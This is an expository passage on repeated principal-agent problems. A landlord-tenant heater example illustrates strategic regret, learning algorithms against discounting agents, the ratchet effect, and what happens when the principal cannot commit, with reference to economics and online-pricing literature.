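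Zhang and Conitzer also ran their algorithms on artificial environments. As the two sides' interests diverged, policies that ignored the agent's incentives lost value much faster than the optimal ones. It was easier to cooperate with patient agents and to exploit myopic ones.

In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) work backwards through the rounds, tracking which pairs of payoffs the principal and the agent could still reach, so they don't have to list every history. This finds a policy within any chosen ε of the best one, in time that grows polynomially in 1/ε. But the method requires both sides to learn, at the end of each round, the state and everything else that was hidden during it. The landlord's case doesn't meet this requirement, because she never sees her tenant's gap.

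These hardness results apply to general environments, in which states change and actions have lasting effects. The landlord's problem is much simpler if the tenant's gap is fixed, she and the tenant discount the future equally, and she can offer any amount. She only has to find the best offer for a single week and commit to repeating it.

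## Learning slowly from an agent who discounts the future

To choose the best constant offer, the landlord has to know how likely each reservation gap is. Without this prior, she may offer the wrong amount and lose money every week of the arrangement. She would do better to learn from the tenant's responses, but he knows that she is learning. She can still learn at a modest cost if she can commit to a policy and he cares less about the future than she does.

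### Strategic regret

*Strategic regret* is how much worse the principal does with a strategic agent than with the best fixed offer to a truthful one. Amin and colleagues introduced it for a seller, whose regret is lost revenue. The landlord's regret is extra cost.

In the original heater example, the landlord's strategic regret against the low-gap tenant is the 12 dollars that his false refusal cost her. Her ordinary regret, measured against the best fixed offer given the responses she actually saw, is only 4 dollars.

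Over a longer horizon, the important quantity is the growth rate of regret. A constant offer of 6 dollars overpays the low-gap tenant by 4 dollars a week. A constant offer of 2 dollars leaves the high-gap tenant's heater on, which also costs her 4 dollars a week more than necessary. Each constant offer therefore gives her a regret of 4H dollars over H weeks against one of the tenants. A learning policy is worthwhile if its regret grows more slowly than H, because its average loss per week then approaches zero.

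### Why the agent has to discount

Amin and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the agent doesn't discount the future. The heater example shows why. Suppose the landlord can offer any amount, so the best fixed offers are 0.50 for the low-gap tenant and 5.50 for the high-gap one. For any policy, let q be the share of weeks in which the high-gap tenant switches the heater off when he responds in his own interest.

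- In the other weeks, the landlord pays 10 dollars for heating instead of 5.50 for switching it off. Her regret against the high-gap tenant is therefore at least 4.50(1 − q) a week.
- As before, the low-gap tenant can gain at least 5q a week by copying the high-gap tenant, so her regret against him is at least 5q a week.

The first loss is small only when q is close to 1, and the second only when q is close to 0. The best compromise is a q of about 0.47, which makes both losses about 2.37 dollars a week. Whatever policy she chooses, her regret over a year is at least 123 dollars with one of the two tenants.

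Amin and colleagues give a more general proof, which reduces the repeated game to a one-round sale. The buyer states her value, and the seller picks a round at random, giving later rounds less weight if the buyer discounts them. The seller then does whatever would have happened in that round with a strategic buyer of the stated value. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the plan for her true value is already the best one for her. But no one-round sale that keeps buyers honest can collect nearly the full value from all of them, because a price low enough to sell to buyers with low values gives up revenue from buyers with high values.

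The theorem implies that, for values between 0 and 1, some buyer causes a regret of at least E/12, where E is the agent's *effective horizon*, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … over the H rounds. Without discounting, E equals H, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. At γ = 0.9, E never exceeds 10, so the bound stays below 1 however many rounds there are.

Discounting helps the principal because the agent must give something up now for later gains that it values less, while the principal values every round equally. Amin and colleagues think this difference in patience is realistic for online advertising, where sellers can wait for revenue but an advertisement for a film loses most of its value soon after the release. It would not be realistic for a landlord who is as impatient as her tenant.

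### Changing the offer slowly

The simplest algorithm in Amin and colleagues' paper starts with a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and keeps the first price the buyer accepts. The landlord could similarly start at zero and raise her offer a little after each refusal.

Suppose she raises it by s dollars each time. If the tenant waits another week, he loses this week's gain but gets s dollars more in every later week. With no fixed end to the arrangement, he accepts once his weekly gain reaches γs/(1 − γ), which is nine times s at γ = 0.9. For the tenant with a gap of 5.50, this gives the following results, in dollars:

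| Rise after each refusal | Offer he accepts | Weeks he refuses | Weekly overpayment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 20 | 4.50 |
| 0.10 | 6.40 | 64 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 119 | 0.45 |

With large rises, she overpays for the rest of the arrangement. In the first row, she pays as much as the heating would have cost her. With small rises, she pays for heating through many weeks of refusals. The best rise shrinks in proportion to 1/√H as the horizon H grows, and her regret then grows in proportion to √H.

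For the pricing version, Amin and colleagues prove a regret bound on the order of E√H when the buyer's value is fixed. To choose the size of the price cuts, the seller needs to know H but not γ. At γ = 0.9 and over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 4,000, compared with the 10,000 that the seller could earn at most. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that a seller who knows γ can reduce the bound to the order of √(EH). They also show that no algorithm that only lowers its price until the first acceptance can achieve regret below the order of √H, even with a truthful buyer.

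### Delaying the effect of a response

The landlord can instead make each response affect her offers only much later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for games in which one party commits to an action and the other responds. The agent in the model knows the principal's algorithm and discounts the future by a constant factor γ. Its preferences may be fixed or vary from round to round.

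Suppose the agent's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and its response in round n can't affect any offer before round n + D. (Here D is the delay, not the principal's saving as in the comparison with prices.) The agent is considering a misreport in round n.

1. The offers in rounds n + 1 to n + D − 1 will be the same whatever the agent does now. It can respond to them in the same way and earn the same amount.
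2. From round n + D onwards, the misreport may improve the offers. At best, it raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 1 in every remaining round.
3. Viewed from round n, these gains are worth at most γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + …, which adds up to γᴰ/(1 − γ).
4. The agent therefore never sacrifices more than γᴰ/(1 − γ) in round n.

This is the two-round discount condition, except that the gain arrives after D rounds instead of one. The principal can choose the largest sacrifice it will tolerate and solve for D. A tolerance of 0.05 requires a delay of 51 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 757 at γ = 0.99. Haghtalab and colleagues use a simpler formula, E · ln(E/0.05) with E = 1/(1 − γ), which gives slightly longer delays of 53 and 761 rounds.

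If the tenant's gain can't exceed 6 dollars a week, a tolerance of 0.05 means 30 cents. With a 51-week delay, the landlord can be sure that the tenant will accept any offer more than 30 cents above his gap. But she must wait almost a year to use each answer, even though a tenant with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 is very impatient.

More frequent offers wouldn't shorten the delay. If she made daily offers and the tenant's weekly discount rate stayed the same, his daily discount factor would be about 0.985. The delay would then be 479 days, or about 68 weeks.

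The usefulness of the delay also depends on why the agent discounts the future. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that the agent might leave after any round and be replaced by someone from the same population. (They give the probability of leaving as γ, but it should be 1 − γ.) A tenant with a 10% chance of moving out each week has less than a 0.5% chance of still being there after 51 weeks. The landlord would nearly always be using the tenant's answer to set offers for his successors, so it would help her only if their preferences resembled his. The delay is more useful with an agent who stays but is impatient for other reasons.

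### Using the time between answers

A principal can convert an ordinary learning algorithm into a delayed one by rotating through D copies of it. With a delay of 51, the first copy makes the offers in weeks 1, 52 and 103, and the second in weeks 2, 53 and 104. Each copy learns only from responses to its own offers. This method is simple, but every copy has to learn the same thing separately, so the total regret can be up to D times that of a single copy.

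*Batching* is often more efficient. The principal fixes the offers for a block of rounds in advance and updates its policy only when the block ends. Batching alone doesn't guarantee a long delay, because the last response in one block can affect the first offer in the next. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running two copies of the learning algorithm in alternate blocks. The principal then doesn't use a response from the first block until the third, so even the last response in a block is delayed by a full block. This at most doubles the regret.

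For a fixed reservation gap, the landlord needs to make only one informative offer in each block. She can then spend the waiting time offering an amount she is confident the tenant will accept. His responses during the wait don't affect later offers, so he has no reason to misreport them.

### Allowing for slightly wrong answers

Even with a delay, the tenant can gain by misreporting when an offer is close to his gap. If the tolerance is 30 cents and he refuses 5 dollars, the landlord can conclude only that his gap is above 4.70. An ordinary binary search would rule out everything below 5, and could never correct the error if his gap were actually below 5.

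Haghtalab and colleagues therefore add a margin to binary search. The principal offers the midpoint of the remaining range but allows for an error of a quarter of the range's width. Suppose the landlord knows only that the gap is between 0 and 8 dollars. She offers 4, with a margin of 2. If the tenant refuses, she concludes the gap is between 2 and 8. She then offers 5, with a margin of 1.50, and if he accepts, the range becomes 2 to 6.50. Each answer leaves three-quarters of the range, compared with half in an ordinary binary search.

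The margin shrinks with the range, so later questions need longer waits. At γ = 0.9, the first wait is about 37 rounds, and each later wait is about three rounds longer than the one before. But the landlord's overpayment during the waits falls by about a quarter with each question, so the total stays limited even if the search is long.

The pricing version has regret on the order of log H + E log E. Over 10,000 rounds at γ = 0.9, the search takes 33 questions spread over about 2,800 rounds. The largest possible losses add up to a regret below 300, compared with the guarantee of about 4,000 for slow price cuts.

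A near-indifferent agent can also seriously harm the principal after the search is over. If the landlord offers exactly the tenant's gap, the tenant loses nothing by refusing, but the landlord has to pay for a week of heating. Haghtalab and colleagues find the same problem in a security game, where a defender divides guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one. An attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may choose the one that is worse for the defender. In both cases, the principal has to move slightly away from the point of indifference. The landlord can do this by offering a little more than her estimate of the gap.

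### When the principal doesn't know the discount factor

The landlord can't calculate the right delay without knowing how patient the tenant is. If the delay is too short, he may mislead her, and if it is too long, she learns more slowly than necessary.

Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method designed for corrupted data. The principal runs several searches at once. The first has a delay of 2 rounds and uses every second round, the next has a delay of 4 and uses every fourth, and so on, with the delay doubling each time. Each search keeps its own range for the agent's gap.

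Suppose a search is reliable only if its delay is at least 51 rounds. Then the ranges from searches with delays of 64 or more contain the true gap, but the ranges from shorter delays may not. The principal doesn't know this threshold, so it starts with the range from the longest delay and adds the ranges from shorter delays one at a time, stopping when no amount lies in all of them.

The reliable ranges always overlap, because they all contain the true gap. The principal therefore gets at least as far as the search with a delay of 64, and the amount it settles on must lie within that search's range, even if the agent gives misleading answers to the quicker searches. For a fixed gap, the regret is on the order of log H · (E + log H), ignoring smaller factors. Not knowing γ therefore multiplies the patience-dependent part of the regret by roughly log H.

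### Repeating an offer after a refusal

Mohri and Muñoz Medina discourage false refusals more directly. When the buyer refuses a price, the seller repeats it until the buyer has seen it m times, then lowers it. To get a lower price, the buyer has to give up m rounds of gains, and by then the lower price is worth less to her.

They prove that a strategic buyer with value v refuses a price p only if

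v − p < γᵐ(a + γb) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)],

where a is the furthest the price could later fall below p, and b is how much it would rise after an acceptance. In a binary search that opens at 0.50, a is at most 0.50 and b is 0.25. At γ = 0.9, repeating the price 20 times gives a limit of about 1, which rules nothing out. With 40 repetitions, the buyer refuses only if her value is less than 0.11 above the price, and with 60 the limit is about 0.01.

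Because each refusal now takes up many rounds, the seller needs a search that causes few refusals. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use Kleinberg and Leighton's, which raises the price in large steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and continues in smaller steps. The step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before.

The landlord would start her search with a generous offer and lower it in steps. A refusal costs her the whole saving for that week, while an offer that is slightly too high costs her only the difference. With a truthful tenant, each step size causes at most one refusal. For example, when a range 1/16 wide remains, she can make at most 16 offers in steps of 1/256. She overpays by at most 1/16 on each, so by at most 1 in total. She needs on the order of log log H step sizes, which grows extremely slowly. Over 10,000 rounds,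 the fifth size, 1/65,536, is too small to matter.

*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) reports regret on the order of log H · log log H when repetition is added to deal with strategic buyers. The seller has to know the horizon in advance.

### Why raising the offer can cause lasting losses

Drutsa studies sellers who don't know how long the game will last and who face a buyer with a fixed value. One result concerns algorithms that never go above a refused price after lowering it, or below an accepted price after raising it. If such an algorithm can lower its first price and then lower it again, some buyer will cause regret that grows in proportion to H, however heavily she discounts. The result doesn't require a constant discount factor.

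In the landlord's case, a fall in price corresponds to a rise in the incentive. Suppose she offers $1.50, then raises the offer to $3 after one refusal and to $4.50 after another. Once the tenant has refused an amount and she has raised the offer, she never again offers less than the amount he refused, and if he accepts an amount, she never offers more than that afterward.

A tenant with a gap of $2.90 and a discount factor of 0.9 truthfully refuses $1.50. If he then accepts $3, he can never gain more than 10 cents a week, which is worth at most $1 in total. If he refuses it, he can accept $4.50 the next week, and that gain alone is worth $1.44 to him now. So he refuses $3. The landlord can then never offer him less than $3, although he would have taken $2.90, so she loses at least 10 cents every week from then on.

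The calculation does not use the first rise, from 1.50 to 3. Drutsa states the result for two price decreases, but a single decrease from the opening price seems to be enough.

If the landlord repeats each refused offer several times, fewer tenants gain by refusing falsely, but some will always have gaps close enough to the offer that they still gain. If she knows the horizon, she can keep the total loss small by repeating offers more times in longer arrangements. Without a known horizon, any fixed number of repetitions eventually leads to a large loss.

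### Returning to an earlier offer

The landlord can prevent this lasting loss by reconsidering amounts that the tenant has refused. PRRFES, an algorithm from Drutsa's earlier work, uses the fast search with repeated prices. After a refusal, it returns to the last accepted price for a while, then tries higher prices again in smaller steps. These can include prices above the one refused, so a false refusal gives the buyer only a temporary advantage.

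The regret is on the order of log log H, which is the slowest growth possible even with a truthful buyer. With γ = 0.9 and 29 repetitions, Drutsa's formula gives a bound of about 190 over 10,000 rounds.

Drutsa also constructs a version that never lowers its price. In the landlord's equivalent, she would start with her highest offer and never raise it. If the tenant accepts, she moves towards a lower offer. If he refuses, she makes him wait and then offers the same amount again. Refusing can therefore stop the reductions, but it can't get him a higher offer.

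If the wait is too short, a tenant with a low gap will refuse 6 dollars just to prevent a reduction to 5. If it is too long, a tenant with a gap of 5.50 will accept 6 even though this leads to offers he has to refuse. Accepting gains him 50 cents once. If he refuses for 20 weeks and then receives 6 dollars for a long time, his gain is worth about 61 cents at γ = 0.9, so he refuses. After a 25-week wait, it would be worth only about 36 cents, so he would accept. Drutsa's conditions allow between 16 and 21 refusals at this discount factor. They can't always be met if γ is below about 0.618, so the proof, which assumes a constant discount factor, covers only more patient buyers.

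For an agent with a fixed gap and a constant discount factor, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Order of regret | Requires knowing H |
|---|---|---|
| Change the offer slowly | E√H | Yes |
| Fast search with repeated offers | log H · log log H (for fixed γ) | Yes |
| Fast search that returns to refused offers | log log H (for fixed γ) | No |
| Binary search with margins and delays | log H + E log E | Yes |

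When γ is fixed, the third method's regret grows most slowly, but it also depends on the agent's patience. Haghtalab and colleagues give Drutsa's bound as E log E · log log H, so their own method has the better bound when E is at least on the order of log H. No method can achieve regret below the order of log log H + E.

### Agents whose preferences change

So far, the tenant's gap has been the same every week. If he uses the spare room in some weeks and not in others, the landlord has to learn how often each gap occurs, and she learns much less from a single answer.

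Amin and colleagues consider a buyer whose value comes from the same unknown distribution in every round. The seller has a finite list of prices and divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it tries every price for a set number of rounds and then uses the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer responds honestly in these later rounds, because they don't affect any future price. She may lie during the trials, but with more trials she has to give up more purchases to change which price the seller chooses.

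Their regret bound is on the order of Hᵃ + E^(1/a), where the seller chooses a between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms are 100 when a = 0.5, H = 10,000 and E = 10. If E rises to 100, the second term alone is 10,000, which equals H, so the guarantee is useless. The proof also assumes that a small change in price has only a small effect on the probability of a sale.

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the bound to about √H + E, again leaving out logarithms. In the case with E = 100, each term is 100. Their method tries several prices in turn and drops those that are clearly worse, while allowing for delayed and slightly dishonest responses. It isn't limited to a fixed list of prices, but it requires a smooth distribution with a single best price.

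*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which the agent's private type changes every round and the agent also takes a hidden action. The principal announces how it will respond to each possible report, the agent reports a type, and the principal acts on the report. The principal sees only its own reward and knows neither γ nor the horizon. The agent knows everything about the game, including the principal's algorithm.

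In the landlord's version, the tenant would say each week how much he needs the room, and she would choose her offer according to probabilities she had announced for each answer. Their algorithm has three parts:

- The principal delays its use of new information, so that a report can't cost the agent much in the current round for the sake of later gains. During the delay, it repeats its previous rule or uses one that ignores the report.
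- It learns each type's preferences by a method similar to binary search. It offers the agent carefully chosen alternatives and narrows down the preferences that could explain the reports.
- It then looks for the most profitable rule. It is optimistic about its own rewards, so that it tries promising rules, but cautious about the agent's incentives.

This caution is needed because the principal's estimates of the agent's preferences are never exact. If, by those estimates, a rule makes honesty only slightly better than lying, the agent may in fact prefer to lie. Wu and colleagues therefore leave a safety margin, as Haghtalab and colleagues do for a single price.

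The regret is on the order of √H, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the game. It is measured against the best rule the principal could use if it knew all the preferences and the agent were myopic. The result requires a finite number of types, each with distinct preferences and a positive probability.

It also requires the types to be independent across rounds. This would be reasonable if the tenant's work in the spare room depended on unpredictable weekly deadlines. If he works there for months at a time, his need for the room this week helps predict his need next week, and the guarantee no longer applies.

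## When the principal cannot commit

One of the landlord's plans for the electric heater was to offer 2 dollars first, then 5 after an acceptance or 6 after a refusal. The tenant answered honestly only because the landlord had committed to paying the 5. Once the tenant has accepted 2, the landlord knows that 2 is enough. If she is not bound by the plan, she will offer 2 again, and a tenant who expects this will refuse the first offer.

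The *ratchet effect* occurs when an agent hides its type because it expects the principal to withdraw good terms after learning it. Bhaskar (2014) recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that the effect came up early in discussions of Soviet planning. A factory that met its target got a higher one for later years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Studies of capitalist workplaces found that workers deliberately limited their output and punished colleagues who produced more.

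To predict behaviour without commitment, economists usually look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a plan for each side and beliefs for the principal. Each side's plan must be the best it can do from every point in the game onward, given its beliefs and the other side's plan. The principal must also update its beliefs from what each type of agent actually does in equilibrium, which may differ from what a truthful agent would do. If both kinds of tenant refuse 2 dollars, for example, the landlord learns nothing from a refusal. The definition does not restrict her beliefs after a response she expected from neither kind.

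### Two weeks without commitment

As before, the tenant's gap is equally likely to be 0.50 or 5.50, heating costs the landlord 10 dollars a week, and she can offer 2, 5 or 6. Neither side discounts the second week.

We start from that week, when the tenant answers honestly because there are no later offers to influence. If the landlord thinks the gap is low with probability μ, offering 2 costs her 10 − 8μ on average, and offering 6 costs her 6. So she offers 2 if μ is above one half and 6 if it is below. At exactly one half, the two offers cost her the same on average.

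Now suppose the landlord opens with 2. If the low-gap tenant always accepted, she would take a refusal as proof of a high gap and offer 6, and he would then do better by refusing, as in the original example. The same is true if he accepts only some of the time, because a refusal would still make a high gap more likely than a low one, and she would still offer 6. In equilibrium both types of tenant always refuse, so she enters the second week with the beliefs she started with. She is then indifferent between offering 2 and 6, but she has to offer 6 at least 37.5% of the time for the low-gap tenant to be willing to refuse.

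Opening with 5 works better. If the low-gap tenant accepts, he gains 4.50 and then 1.50, or 6 in total, which is more than the 5.50 he could get by waiting for an offer of 6. The high-gap tenant would lose 50 cents by accepting and then face an offer of 2, so he refuses. The three opening offers compare as follows:

| First offer | Low gap | High gap | Second offer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
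| 2 | Refuses | Refuses | 2 or 6 | 16 |
| 5 | Accepts | Refuses | 2 after an acceptance, 6 after a refusal | 11.50 |
| 6 | Accepts | Accepts | 2 or 6 | 12 |

The landlord opens by offering 5 dollars, at the same expected cost as the committed plan that opened with 2. The low-gap tenant still receives 7 dollars in total, but he now gets 5 in the first week and 2 in the second, instead of 2 and then 5. A landlord who can't be trusted to reward honesty later has to reward it immediately. Having to do so costs her little over two weeks, since even her best committed plan, which uses a coin toss, costs about 10.91 dollars.

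If she could choose any first payment and kept to her list afterwards, a first payment between 4.50 and 6 dollars would separate the two tenants. Below 4.50, the low-gap tenant would rather wait for the 6 dollars. Above 6, the high-gap tenant would take the first payment and refuse the later offer of 2.

### A third week

With a third week, the low-gap tenant has more to lose by revealing his gap. If he accepts the first payment, he gets 2 dollars in each of the remaining two weeks, for a total gain of 3 after subtracting his weekly gap of 0.50. If he refuses and she takes him for a high-gap tenant, he gets 6 in each, for a total gain of 11. The first payment has to make up the difference of 8 and cover his gap that week, so it must be at least 8.50.

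The high-gap tenant gains only 1 dollar over the last two weeks by being honest. He will therefore accept any first payment above 6.50 and turn down the offers of 2 that follow. At 8.50, he gains 3 dollars this way. The two limits move apart as the arrangement gets longer:

| Weeks | Least the low-gap tenant will accept | Most the high-gap tenant will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 8.50 | 6.50 |
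| 4 | 12.50 | 7.00 |

No first payment, however large, can separate the two types of tenant at the start of a three-week arrangement, because a payment large enough to make one type answer truthfully also attracts the other.

The landlord can still separate the tenants later. She can offer 6 in the first week, which both accept, and then follow the two-week plan, for an expected cost of 17.50. This leaves her only one week to use what she learns.

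If the landlord opens with 5 instead, the low-gap tenant randomly accepts one time in five. A refusal then leaves her just uncertain enough to be indifferent between offering 5 again and paying 6 for the rest of the arrangement. She offers 5 again 70% of the time, which makes the tenant indifferent between accepting and refusing her first offer. Her expected cost is 20.70, because she pays for heating after most of her first offers.

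Discounting narrows the gap between the limits again. If the landlord can choose the first payment freely, she can separate the tenants at the start of the three weeks when their discount factor is below about 0.79.

Removing the tenant's freedom to refuse later offers would also help. Suppose that accepting the first payment obliged him to accept 2 dollars in each of the following weeks. The high-gap tenant would then lose 3.50 in each of those weeks, so a first payment of 8.50 would no longer tempt him. The landlord's expected cost would be 17.25. Baron and Besanko found something similar for a regulator that must treat a firm fairly and a firm that must stay in the relationship. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, a working paper that became their 1988 article), Laffont and Tirole note that separation in the first period is possible under this arrangement but not in their own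 model.

### Longer arrangements

The landlord's list of offers is coarse, and it hides how general the problem is. Suppose she can offer any amount. Once she knows that the gap is 0.50, she will offer 0.50 in every later week and leave the tenant with nothing. Passing for a high-gap tenant would have gained him 5 dollars in each of those weeks. She has to compensate him for all of this in the week he reveals himself, but she can't pay more than 5.50 without attracting the high-gap tenant. A payment of 5.50 gives the low-gap tenant a gain of 5, so he will reveal himself only if

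5 ≥ 5(γ + γ² + …).

Over a long horizon, this requires γ to be at most 0.5. The 5 cancels, so the limit is the same for any pair of gaps.

This fits with a result in Schmidt (1993), *Commitment Through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game*. In that model, a buyer offers prices over a fixed number of rounds, and a seller with private costs accepts or rejects them. The seller corresponds to the tenant and the buyer to the landlord. If the seller's discount factor is above 0.5, he can credibly refuse any price below his highest possible cost until the very end of the game, whatever his true cost. Schmidt allows for any number of possible costs.

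Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, had earlier studied a buyer with two possible values. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) write in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* that the two papers imply that, in every equilibrium, the seller sets the price at the buyer's lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds, and the number of these last rounds doesn't grow with the length of the game.

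In the landlord's case, this means offering the highest possible gap nearly every week. The cost depends on how likely that gap is. If 80% of tenants have the low gap, a landlord who could commit would offer $0.50 every week, at an average cost of $2.40. Without commitment, she pays close to $5.50 a week over a long arrangement, because the low-gap tenants can imitate the few high-gap ones.

Writing the offers into a long lease may not solve this. Hart and Tirole also consider parties who sign a long-term contract but can't promise not to renegotiate it. They find that the best such contract closely resembles what happens when a seller of a durable good can't commit to future prices. The heater example shows why. If the lease fixes the offer at 0.50 and the tenant refuses, both sides would gain by replacing it with 5.50. A tenant who expects this has a reason to refuse 0.50 even if he likes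 it.

### Making imitation expensive

The tenant can imitate another type with a single refusal. When an agent chooses how much to produce, it may have to give up a lot of output to imitate another type, and the principal can influence how much it loses by doing so.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner and a firm over two periods. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. In each period, the planner sets a fixed transfer and a bonus for each unit of output. It can't commit to the second period's terms, so it sets them after seeing the firm's first-period output.

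The efficient firm would like the planner to think it inefficient, because the planner would then leave it a profit in the second period. To achieve this, it has to match the inefficient firm's output in the first. Freixas and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how this immediate loss compares with the later profit:

- If the loss is small, both types produce the inefficient firm's output. This is *pooling*, and the planner learns nothing.
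- If the loss is large, each type produces what suits it best in the first period, and the planner learns which it is facing.
- In between, the efficient firm sometimes reveals itself and sometimes imitates, as the low-gap tenant did in the three-week example.

For given first-period terms, only one of these outcomes is possible. In the middle case, the efficient firm hides just often enough to be indifferent between hiding and not hiding, because hiding more often makes its disguise less convincing and less profitable.

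Suppose, for example, that producing y units costs the inefficient firm y²/2 and the efficient firm y²/4. At a bonus of b per unit, the inefficient firm produces b units and the efficient firm produces 2b. The efficient firm loses b²/4 if it imitates the inefficient one. Suppose also that the two types are equally likely, that each dollar the planner transfers costs society another dollar to raise, and that output is worth just enough to justify a payment of 10 dollars a unit. If the planner had only one period, its best bonus would be about 8.57 dollars rather than 10, because a lower bonus reduces the profit it has to leave to an efficient firm.

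With a second period, a bonus of 8.57 separates the types if the firm gives that period a quarter of the weight of the first. The efficient firm would lose about 18 dollars by imitating the less efficient type, to gain a later profit worth 12.50. If the firm weights both periods equally, the later profit is worth 50, and full separation requires a bonus of at least 14.14, which is more than the 10 dollars per unit the planner can justify.

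Freixas and colleagues prove that when a higher bonus always makes imitation more expensive, as it does with costs like these, the best first-period bonus is never below the best one-period bonus. The planner may need to be more generous at the start to learn anything, like the landlord who opens with 5 dollars instead of 2.

### When there are many types

Separating two types is sometimes possible because they are far enough apart. If there is a type at every point in between, each can imitate a near neighbour with almost no loss, as in Dahleh and colleagues' contracts.

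Laffont and Tirole prove that full separation is impossible when the principal cannot commit. In their model, a firm carries out a project for a regulator in each of two periods. The firm's cost is β − e, where β is known only to the firm and e is its effort. The regulator sees the cost and bases the payment on it, but can't commit to the second period's terms.

Suppose every firm revealed its type, β, in the first period. The regulator would then leave the firm no profit in the second. This is an equilibrium only if no firm wants to imitate a neighbouring type, whether higher or lower.

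1. A firm might pretend that its β is slightly higher, say by one dollar. In the second period, the regulator would set terms for a firm whose costs were one dollar higher, and the real firm could meet them with one unit less effort. At the efficient level of effort this saves it about a dollar, which is worth δ dollars in the first period, where δ is the discount factor. To prevent this, the firm's first-period payoff must fall by at least δ for each dollar of pretence.
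2. The firm might instead pretend that its β is slightly lower. The second-period terms would then be too demanding, but the firm could leave before losing anything, and an honest firm would have made no profit in that period either. To prevent this, the first-period payoff must not rise as the firm moves in this direction.

The first condition requires the first-period payoff to fall by at least δ per dollar as a firm moves towards a higher β, and the second requires it not to fall. They can't both hold if δ is above zero, so no first-period payment scheme separates all the types. These are the same two temptations that made separation impossible in the landlord's three-week arrangement. They conflict for the tenant only when he cares enough about later weeks, but with a continuous range of types they conflict for any agent that isn't completely myopic.

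Laffont and Tirole also show that separating the firms into groups is difficult. Suppose effort e costs the firm αe²/2, so the efficient level is 1/α. If firms with similar values of β choose the same cost, the costs that two different groups choose must be at least δ/α apart. When the discount factor δ is 0.9, this gap is 90% of the saving from efficient effort.

When the regulator already knows β fairly precisely, it can hardly do better than to give all firms the same cost target. The only equilibria that might do better are complicated ones in which firms alternate between cost levels infinitely often as β rises. Laffont and Tirole couldn't rule these out, but they argue that a single target is more robust because the alternatives require very exact knowledge of the game. The drawback of a single target is that efficient firms can meet it with little effort, while the least efficient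 ones have to work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything.

The problem remains with a finite number of types if they are close together. Separation may be possible, but as the number of types grows, it requires costs so extreme that no regulator would want them.

Bhaskar reports that Malcomson (2013) extended the impossibility result to relationships that rest on informal agreements, in which the principal need not have all the bargaining power. Bhaskar's own model finds a similar limit without assuming that the agent starts with private information. In the model, a firm and a worker are both unsure how hard a job is. If the worker secretly shirks, the firm sees poor results and concludes that the job is hard, so it offers easier terms next time. To prevent shirking, the firm has to reward good results more strongly, but the worker then gains by working too hard now and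 quitting if the next terms are too demanding. If effort can vary continuously, the firm can't get the worker to choose any level between the minimum and the maximum in the first period.

### A tenant who could have any gap

The accept-or-refuse game also changes when the gap can take any value in a range. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, the landlord can offer any amount, and the arrangement lasts two weeks. If she could commit, she would offer 5 dollars each week and save an average of 5 dollars in total compared with paying for the heating.

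Devanur and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for a seller, and their solution applies directly to the landlord. She first offers 7 dollars. Tenants with gaps below 4 accept, and she then offers them 4. The others refuse, and she offers them 7 again. Her expected saving is 4.50.

Tenants with gaps between 4 and 7 refuse an offer they would gain from, even though refusing doesn't get them a better one. They refuse because accepting would make the next offer lower, whereas the tenant in the original heater example refused because he hoped for a higher one. A tenant with a gap of 5 gains 2 dollars whether he takes the 7 this week or next, because if he takes it this week, the next offer will be too low to benefit him. The tenants who accept are those who would still gain from an offer of 4, and so can profit in both weeks.

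Devanur and colleagues prove that with more than two rounds, no equilibrium exists in which the buyer follows a fixed cutoff in each round and neither side randomises. In the landlord's case, a tenant exactly at the first week's cutoff should be indifferent between accepting and refusing. If he accepts, he will gain nothing later, because she now knows that his gap is no higher than the cutoff and will never offer more. If he refuses, he becomes the easiest to please of those who refused. The next offer will be at least as high as the first, and the one after that will also leave him a gain. He is therefore strictly better off refusing, which contradicts his indifference.

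### Promising not to lower an offer

A landlord who can't commit to a complete plan may still be able to keep a simpler promise, such as never offering less than an amount the tenant has accepted. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who makes the equivalent promise not to raise the price after a purchase. They point out that internet and telephone companies effectively make this promise in one-year and two-year contracts.

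The opposite promise, never to improve an offer after a refusal, is harder to keep. If the tenant refuses because the offer is below his gap, a higher offer could benefit both sides, so neither would want to enforce the promise.

After the tenant accepts, the landlord who has promised not to lower her offer repeats it, because she can't go below it and has no reason to go above it. The tenant's gain from accepting is therefore the same in every remaining week, and he no longer fears a worse offer. He may still refuse in the hope of a better one.

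In equilibrium, the landlord starts low and raises her offer after each refusal. For gaps spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars, she expects to save 4.50 dollars over two weeks, the same as without the promise. The promise matters much more over longer periods. Devanur and colleagues find that, for values between 0 and 1, a seller's revenue over n rounds grows roughly as √(n/2) with the promise. Revenue is n/4 with full commitment, and with no commitment it stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

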